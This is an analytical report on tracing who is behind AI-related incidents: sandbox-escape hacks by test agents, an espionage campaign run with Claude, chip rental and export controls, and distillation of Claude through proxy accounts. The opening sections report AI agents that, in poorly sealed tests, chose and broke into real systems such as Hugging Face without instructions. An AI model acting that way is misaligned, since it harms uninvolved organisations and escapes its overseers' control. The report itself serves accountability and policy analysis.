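Anthropic, Meta and Google had all been testing their models with Irregular, a company that builds test environments. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI, too, blamed incidents involving OpenAI's agents on a misconfiguration by Irregular. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the article is wrong to say that all the incidents revealed so far involved Irregular's test environment.

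The companies described the fault differently. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, according to Reuters (2026). Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", and said it was approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. Irregular first emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running untrusted software.) Irregular later acknowledged that it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*.

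Irregular wrote that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. A professor told The Record that this was probably true but potentially misleading, because Irregular's customers were the AI developers, not the organisations the models had attacked.

Anthropic reports that both companies contributed to its incidents. Irregular chose a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards. Neither company checked thoroughly enough that the environment was sealed. Nobody disputes which models broke in, so better technical evidence about them would not settle how to divide responsibility between developer and contractor. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asking for disclosure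 obligations. If the law held only one company responsible, each would have more reason to blame the other.

A developer can also shift blame to the model. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that describing the Hugging Face attack as an AI acting on its own took some of the blame off OpenAI, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. In the same article, the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer called the attack "almost entirely self-directed". Both can be right, because the agents chose Hugging Face as a target without instructions, but OpenAI chose to run the test and was responsible for containing it.

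### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In these tests, the developers were running their own models. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a campaign in which outsiders used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It called the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers broke into a few of their targets. People supervised the operation, but Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80–90% of the work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

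Anthropic was well placed to investigate because it could see how the hackers used Claude across many targets. The hackers had claimed to work for legitimate security firms, so what they said about themselves was useless as evidence. Anthropic still expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese-sponsored, The Blaze reported.

The public evidence was more useful for understanding the operation than for checking who was behind it. Anthropic described the phases of the attack and the tools that made it possible. In University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, critics complain that a lack of detail left readers guessing what had happened. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* mentions another complaint, that defenders wanted traces to look for on their own networks, and points out that the hackers had relied overwhelmingly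 on open-source tools.

A list of those tools would have done little to confirm the link to China, since anyone can download them. The strongest evidence may have been in account records and the hackers' instructions to Claude, which outsiders could not inspect. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold this evidence, including the privacy of the victims and the risk of teaching other hackers what to avoid. But it also had an interest in who was blamed, because a company whose product has helped hackers may look less careless if the hackers worked for a powerful state. That interest is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it doesn't make the attribution wrong.

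### If the developer had stayed silent

Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI without OpenAI's help. It had the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. This suggested that somebody was testing a model, and few developers had one capable of such an attack. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, which could have demanded records from Modal and the storage service.

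Even so, Hugging Face had not publicly identified OpenAI a week after the attack ended. The agents left some of these clues because they were looking for the answers to a test, and someone who wanted to steal data and conceal their identity could choose less revealing targets. Anthropic's victims were in a worse position, since the two that Anthropic reached did not know they had anything to investigate.

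Developers could therefore be tempted to stay silent. If, for example, victims noticed half of all intrusions and could trace a fifth of those without the developer's help, investigators would identify a silent developer in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of cases. If confessing brought the same penalty as being caught, staying silent would reduce the expected penalty by 90%. For confession to bring a lower expected penalty than silence, a government would have to punish concealed intrusions more than ten times as heavily as admitted ones. This calculation ignores other reasons to confess, such as helping the victim or fearing that an employee will talk. Schneier asks why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law. Such charges might make other developers more careful, but they could also make them less willing to report what they find in their logs.

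Existing proposals would not necessarily require developers to come forward. When two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, they cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty covers only a short list of events, and only when they occur outside structured testing. The duty would probably not have applied to that attack.

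If the intruder had been running an open-weight model on private hardware, investigators would have had no developer's logs to search. Hugging Face could still have recovered records from the launch point, and a provenance test on the agents' text might have identified the model, though not the person running it. Investigators would have had to rely more on traces that recur across a hacking group's attacks, and AI may also make these less useful. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware. If other groups do the same, Uren expects it to become much harder to tell when one group is behind several attacks.

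Identifying the model but not its operator could itself be dangerous. Schneier argues that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. With an open-weight model, that crisis could begin even if nobody in China had taken part, because an intruder anywhere in the world could have downloaded it. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack after Anthropic's models had refused to process the logs.

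## Company and trade records on who rents the computing power

Somebody who trains or runs a dangerous model in secret can avoid leaving logs with another developer, but still needs chips. The most advanced chips pass through several companies that keep invoices, customs declarations and leases. Much of the public evidence from these records comes from efforts to enforce American export controls, which have restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022. The arrangements Chinese companies make to rent chips abroad give an idea of how much investigators could learn about a hidden training project from its hardware suppliers, though renting chips this way isn't necessarily dangerous, or even unlawful.

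### From the chip maker to the final user

The supply chain can have seven links, although one company may fill several of them.

| Link | Example | What it usually knows about the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Its direct buyers, and some of their customers |
| Server builder | Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company | The buyer, and the serial number of each machine |
| Data-centre owner | YTL, which has a site in Johor, Malaysia | The tenant, and how much power it uses |
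| Cloud company | Megaspeed, a Singaporean company | The customer that signs the contract, and how many chips it rents |
| Reseller | A firm that rents capacity and rents it on | The name on its own customer's account |
| Front company | A shell company that rents chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba | Its principal, which it does not disclose |
| Final user | Alibaba | What it trains or runs on the chips |

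The cloud company often owns the servers, while the data-centre owner provides only space, power and cooling. The data-centre owner may not know who is logging in to the servers.

Companies tend to know little about what happens to their hardware after it reaches their own customers. In November 2026, Bloomberg used serial numbers in Chinese documents to identify a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, Gigabyte took three days to announce that it had shipped the rack to a buyer in Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte did not know how the rack had got to Shanghai, and the buyer had promised in writing not to divert it. A serial number identifies where hardware came from but not who moved it, and a provenance test on a model has the same limitation.

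The Malaysian government knew even less about the buyers. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that the trade minister asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them. The government also admitted it had no specific law against re-exporting chips.

### Megaspeed

Changes of ownership can make a company's origins hard to see. Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, which began as the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company, 7Road. In 2023, 7Road sold Megaspeed to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. That November, the British Virgin Islands company sold it to a Singaporean shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

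Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, about 800 times as much, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. The imports included around 136,000 chips, more than half of them from Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell. The gap leaves it unclear who paid for the hardware, but it doesn't prove that Megaspeed had a hidden backer, because a cloud company can borrow to buy chips. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites a partial explanation from the Financial Times, which reported that Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and was still its largest customer.

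Public accounts disagree about who ran Megaspeed. In a letter asking for an investigation, Senator Cotton (2025) named the chief executive as James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, and described 7Road as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* instead names Alice Huang, who has since left. It also reports that Megaspeed obtained its chips through Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) adds that Inspur gave Aivres its present name after the United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023. A search of the records for "Inspur" alone would therefore have missed Aivres.

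The American inquiry has been slow. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took the lead. The two departments published the timeline in November 2026 without announcing any charges.

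Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion, that all the chips were present when it inspected Megaspeed's data centres, and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed said it obeyed the law everywhere it operated. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers either, but the number of imported chips did not match the data centres it could identify. American inspectors had reportedly found servers still in their crates at a Malaysian site in late 2024. The servers might have been awaiting installation or resale, and counting them shows only where they are that day. The absence of Chinese shareholders would not rule out influence by a Chinese lender or by a customer that provides most of the revenue.

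Cutting off one company may not cut off its affiliates. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given permission. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that Malaysian officials were checking whether any of the subsidiary's chips had left the country.

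In November 2026, the United States put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies on a trade blacklist because of the risk that they would divert chips. One of the five, MSFusion, denied any shareholding link with Megaspeed, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*. A government has to blacklist enough companies to leave the culprit no front to use, without punishing firms that did nothing. Megaspeed still denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to review its stock of chips. It had already lost its place at a Malaysian data centre, whose owner told lenders in February that another cloud provider would take over, but gave no reason. The company has suffered serious commercial penalties, though no court has yet considered whether it broke the law.

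### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and use them over the internet, without bringing them into China as smugglers do. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. These figures don't include rented chips.

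Until November 2026, US authorities generally treated renting computing power as lawful. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 official opinion that a company providing computing capacity does not export anything to the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. The Information reported that Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies offered to rent Chinese customers Nvidia chips located outside China.

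Accusations can blur the distinction between obtaining chips illegally and renting them. After the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, a White House official accused it of both obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, the BIS then began compiling two lists, one of countries with black markets in chips and one of countries where Chinese firms rented them. Such renting was not illegal at the time.

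Alibaba's reported arrangement was of this second kind. It used chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed but did not deal with Megaspeed directly. Megaspeed's customer was a Singaporean shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix operated the hardware for Alibaba at YTL's data centre in Johor. YTL called the allegations speculative and said it provided space to several customers. Both accounts could be largely accurate if YTL knew its tenant but not its tenant's customers.

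Since the rules allowed Alibaba to rent chips, its use of a shell company is only weak evidence that it had something unlawful to hide. Suppose 10% of large foreign rentals conceal a dangerous project, and 90% of those projects use a shell company. If 60% of harmless customers also use one, perhaps to avoid publicity, finding a shell company raises the chance of a dangerous project only from 10% to about 14%.

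A smaller company, INF Tech, rented access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes INF Tech as a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. An Indonesian firm supplied the computing power from 32 server racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips in total. INF Tech was not on the American blacklist, and the article presents the rental as legal.

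### Searching public records

Investigators without access to private contracts can look for restricted chips in public records. C4ADS, a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users (*Covert Compute*, 2026).

Chinese universities and research institutes buy some restricted chips directly. Contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 covered at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and that the suppliers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. For example, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100 chips from a company that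 was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The United States has restricted the A100 since October 2022.

C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third route is opaque ownership, and C4ADS's main example is Megaspeed. C4ADS concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which is weaker than its findings about contracts and shipments.

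The 56 chips and 50 shipments come to about $15 million, or 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. The records are better for identifying particular buyers and intermediaries than for measuring how many chips reach China. Some of the individual cases are also inconclusive, because one of the listed documents is an invitation to bid for a contract that the university had not yet awarded, and a reseller could in principle be selling A100s it imported before the ban.

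### What the records leave out

Some of the Chinese contracts include the buyer's intended use for the chips at the time of purchase. The telecommunications institute intended its four A100s for a communications management platform, and a maritime university wanted chips to control a container terminal remotely. The contracts don't record what the buyers later ran on the chips.

Rental records also don't show what the chips were used for. If a customer rents 2,304 chips for 90 days, the invoice will show about 5 million chip-hours. The customer might have trained a medical chatbot, answered the public's questions with an existing model, or removed the safeguards from hundreds of open-weight models, and the bill would be the same. A government with complete records of ownership and payment therefore still couldn't tell which of the renters, if any, had made a dangerous model.

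Training data can also reach a data centre without appearing in the provider's network logs. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was trying to verify the report.

Rental records are more useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose a provenance test shows that an unsigned model was trained from scratch, and its size suggests that training required 20,000 advanced chips for three months. A government with good records might find only a dozen customers who had that many chips at the right time. If the model is instead a fine-tuned open-weight model, eight chips for a few days might have been enough, and many thousands of customers could have made it.

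### The remote-access bill and the new rule

American lawmakers have tried to extend export controls to chip rentals. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of chips much as it regulates chip exports. The Senate had not passed it by late 2026, when several lawmakers hoped to attach it and related bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

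The Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, but in mid-November its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule on remote access to GPUs, "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

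- Anyone who exports advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power.
- Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence wherever they go in those countries, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The exporter must then report each month who received them.

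The BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is its peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data centre crosses the threshold when it gives the companies in question more than 12 million TPP altogether. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that this takes 758 H100 chips, or 223 of the newer B300s. On its figures, INF Tech's 32 racks total about 83 million TPP (32 × 2,592,000), nearly seven times the threshold. To continue, a data centre that was already providing such a service must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date.

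It's unclear whether the BIS had the authority to do all this without the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the BIS had previously advised that computing services were outside its regulations, and had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The BIS now also argues that rentals have been illegal since 2023 if a company from one of the restricted countries used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". If courts accept them, some arrangements in which no chip moved would turn out to have been violations, though companies considered them lawful.

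### Checking customers' identities

The new rule relies mainly on customer identity checks. A chip seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are, and the data centre has to find out whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt, which discourages sellers from staying deliberately ignorant. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule also applies if a data centre changes how it uses chips after they arrive.

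These checks could reveal Alibaba's ownership of the Singaporean shell company if the shell disclosed its Cayman Islands parent. They would work less well against a reseller with no Chinese owners. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule covers indirect access, including when a customer from another country trains or supplies a model for a Chinese user. But the data centre's operator may not know about that user. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

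Each extra reseller between a data centre and the final user makes it less likely that the data centre's operator will learn who that user is. Suppose the user rents from one reseller, which rents from another, which rents from the data centre. If each of these three customers has an 80% chance of truthfully passing on the information it is asked for, the operator has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, chance of learning who the user is. A culprit can make that chance much lower by choosing a dishonest reseller.

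Under the BIS's reading, the older rule might not cover a data centre with two Chinese customers that each use 40% of its chips, because neither uses more than half. Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell to anyone who rents out more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. This policy would count the two customers together, as the new rule does.

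A Chinese user could still stay just below the threshold by renting 222 B300 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres. The total would be 2,220 chips, nearly as many as INF Tech had. The BIS treats data centres that share work over a network as one, so this approach would suit fine-tuning many small models better than training a single large one.

The rule does not cover chips in the United States. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. But a provider that sees only a reseller's account may have nothing to report.

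### Reporting and classifying the work

Governments could instead require reports of training runs that use more than a set number of operations, such as 10^26. On the National Law Review's figures, a B200 chip can perform up to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would then need about a year and a half to reach the threshold. The cluster is far above the new rule's limit on chips, but it could complete several substantial training runs without triggering a report.

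A duty on developers to report depends on their honesty, and the developer of a hidden project is unlikely to report it. A duty on compute providers avoids this problem, but it can fail when developers rent through resellers, an arrangement called nested tenancy. If a developer rents a quarter of its chips from each of four resellers in the same data centre, each reseller sees only a quarter of the run. The company that operates the hardware could see all the chips working together, so it would be better placed to report. But it could also mistakenly report a reseller with hundreds of small customers as one large project.

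The operator could try to tell these apart by classifying workloads from usage data, without reading the customers' files. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange data at regular intervals. Chips that answer the public's queries tend to be busier at some times of day than others. These patterns come from the machines, so they remain even when another company's name is on the contract. Nested tenancy therefore hinders classification less than it hinders identity checks.

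Classifying a computing job identifies the kind of work, but not who is doing it or how dangerous the result will be. Training a medical model and a hacking model could produce similar patterns. A developer might also disguise a training run by pausing it or mixing it with other work, though this would slow the run. A short fine-tuning job could be hard to find among thousands of harmless ones. The operator also has to be trustworthy, which is a problem if it is itself under suspicion.

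The new rule exempts data centres that provide the restricted companies with computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, provided that the exporter tells the BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that generate text, images or software. Usage data might help to check whether a data centre qualifies, since activity on a recommendation system for shoppers should rise and fall with their daily habits. However, a reseller's false declaration could mislead an exporter that relied on paperwork.

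### Verifying where the chips are

Location checks are the most direct remedy for smuggling. In late 2026, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking technology. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require chip makers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. Such a system might have revealed the rack in Shanghai when someone first switched it on, instead of about a year after Gigabyte shipped it. Smugglers would try to disable the tracking or send it false signals, but a chip that stopped reporting its location would at least give investigators a reason to visit.

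Nested tenancy doesn't interfere with these checks, because a chip's location doesn't depend on how many companies rent it. For the same reason, the checks reveal nothing about the tenants. INF Tech's chips would have appeared in Indonesia, where the supplier was supposed to keep them, no matter who used them or why.

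## Account records on who is copying a model

A developer can save computing power by distilling another company's model, but it must collect a great many answers from that model. The company that runs the model keeps records of the accounts that requested them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes how the company used such records to trace copying of Claude to three Chinese developers. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges (a prompt and its answer) to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all.

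Distillation is common, and Anthropic uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. It complained that the three labs broke its terms of service and that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The labs allegedly got around this by buying access from proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

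### Linking the accounts to one another

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each over weeks to months, so a typical account might not have looked unusual. An investigator has to look for features that accounts share. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is gathering training data. The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent their requests in sync and shared payment methods.

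In a later case, more than 3,500 accounts used the same fixed prompt to make Claude write out its reasoning. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), this prompt let Anthropic attribute all the activity to one coordinated effort.

Accounts that send the same prompt may not belong to the same operator, because many programs add the same instructions to every user's request. Thousands of unrelated customers of one coding tool would share a prompt in this way. A single operator is more likely if the accounts share payment details, or if few ordinary users would need the prompt. That operator could still be the proxy service, so the investigator needs other evidence to identify the service's customer.

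### Linking the accounts to a company

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions and listed several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Related network addresses | Requests came through the same connection, perhaps the lab's own | The address belongs to a proxy service with many customers |
| Request metadata (data sent along with a prompt) that led to specific DeepSeek researchers | Those people used the accounts | They acted without the firm's approval, or somebody used their details |
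| Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | People with authority at the firm used the accounts | An impostor, or a coincidence if the match was loose |
| Signs of shared infrastructure, such as the same servers | Requests came from systems that the lab uses | Other companies rent the same systems |
| Timing that fitted MiniMax's published product plans | The requests served one of the firm's projects | Outsiders can read the plans too |
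| Reports from other companies that had seen the same actors | The pattern was not peculiar to Anthropic's records | The companies had exchanged leads and shared a mistake |

The metadata may be the best evidence that a particular person used an account, but its strength depends on details that Anthropic did not publish. A work email address would be much more convincing than a common surname.

Even matching an account to an employee with certainty would not prove that the firm ordered the copying, but the scale of the copying can help show whether it did. If each exchange cost 5 cents, DeepSeek's exchanges would have cost about $7,500, which a few researchers might have spent on their own initiative. MiniMax's would have cost about $650,000. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that somebody was managing the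 work. Cost is weaker evidence if the proxy services paid with stolen cards, as Anthropic says they often do.

It is harder still to show that a lab trained a released model on the answers. The provider normally can't see what happens to the answers after they leave its servers, and a lab might have used some of them only to compare Claude with its own model. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the labs' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. Tests on the finished model might provide separate evidence, though they are less reliable when several developers have trained models on each other's outputs.

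### The September report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
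| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Moonshot's total was nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

Anthropic's count for Alibaba also grew quickly. In a June letter to two senators, the company reported 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figure is 122 million higher and covers an overlapping period. Even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the additional exchanges would take about 41 days. Alibaba may have copied much faster after the letter, or Anthropic may have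 found earlier traffic it had missed.

The September report contains better evidence about training, because some labs used Claude to do part of the work. SenseTime had Claude write the software that prepared the copied data, and then launch and monitor training runs. Zhipu had Claude clean up its own recorded reasoning for use in training. If Anthropic read these requests correctly, its records cover a stage that a provider would not normally see.

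The evidence about Xiaomi's intentions is weaker. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro, which it had first tested anonymously as Hunter Alpha, to collect conversations that it could replay through Claude. Most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. But Xiaomi could also have launched the trial to attract customers and decided later to use the conversations.

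### What resellers hide

After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so knowing that an account belonged to the pool was not enough to identify the lab using it.

Mixed traffic can also inflate the count against a lab that did take part. Suppose a proxy network sends Claude 10 million exchanges in a month, of which 3 million are for one lab. An investigator who found the lab's staff in the network and attributed all 10 million exchanges to the lab would overstate its use more than threefold. Counting only requests that contained the lab's prompt would avoid this but miss any requests the lab had worded differently.

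The labs can also be resellers. Anthropic reports that Moonshot secretly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek similarly passed on requests containing data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. An investigator relying on the content of these requests might have accused the Chinese military or the Russian government of getting around Anthropic's restrictions. According to Anthropic, the users had chosen a Chinese model and probably did not know that Claude was answering.

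A lab can avoid using accounts by buying copies of other people's conversations with a model. SenseTime obtained some of its data from vendors that had recorded exchanges between Claude and users of other companies' services. Anthropic's records of those exchanges would point to the users or the service and contain no trace of the eventual buyer.

MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. As evidence of the service's purpose, Anthropic notes that it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's or any other Chinese model. This is weak evidence by itself, because people in China can get Chinese models directly, so an independent reseller might not bother to offer them. Anthropic has not published the evidence that connects the shell company to MiniMax.

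### Replies and doubts

None of the three labs accused in February had replied to Fox News when it published its article, and iTnews' *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says* also reports that they did not immediately respond. Their silence is poor evidence of guilt, since an innocent company might also prefer not to prolong the story. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the American government's later accusations, calling them "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes.

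Much of the published criticism concerns Anthropic's motives. The company competes with the labs it accused and has long supported restrictions on chip sales to China. Its February announcement argued that distillation strengthened the case for those restrictions, as an analysis from Fudan University (2026) also notes. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined in January 2025 to take a position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. He may have changed his mind because of the account records, or because the accusation had become useful.

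Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical online reaction and mentions the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid to settle a case about books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The accusation affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it is irrelevant to who used the accounts.

A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic published counts and descriptions but not the network addresses, metadata or logs behind them, and it gave no error rate. An independent reviewer could estimate one by mixing records from the alleged campaigns with those of known customers, removing the labels, and seeing how often Anthropic's investigators named the wrong company. This test would not require Anthropic to publish its customers' data or show distillers which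 clues identified them.

### Accusations by other companies and governments

Earlier in February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that Chinese companies continued to "free-ride" on its work and that of other American labs, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026). Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Accusations from three companies are more convincing than an accusation from one, but all three compete with Chinese developers, and their accusations are not fully independent if the companies share leads.

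On 23 April, the White House followed with a memo by Michael Kratsios. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned such campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He blamed entities based mainly in China but, according to Particle.news' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy U.S. AI Models*, did not name any firm.

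In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China). Anthropic's list of seven firms, published two days later, includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun. Both lists can be right, because the agencies also considered copying from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

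The agencies wrote that the firms had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying that the government ordered the copying. It is compatible with Anthropic's statement in February, as summarised by Particle.news, that it had no evidence of direct government coordination.

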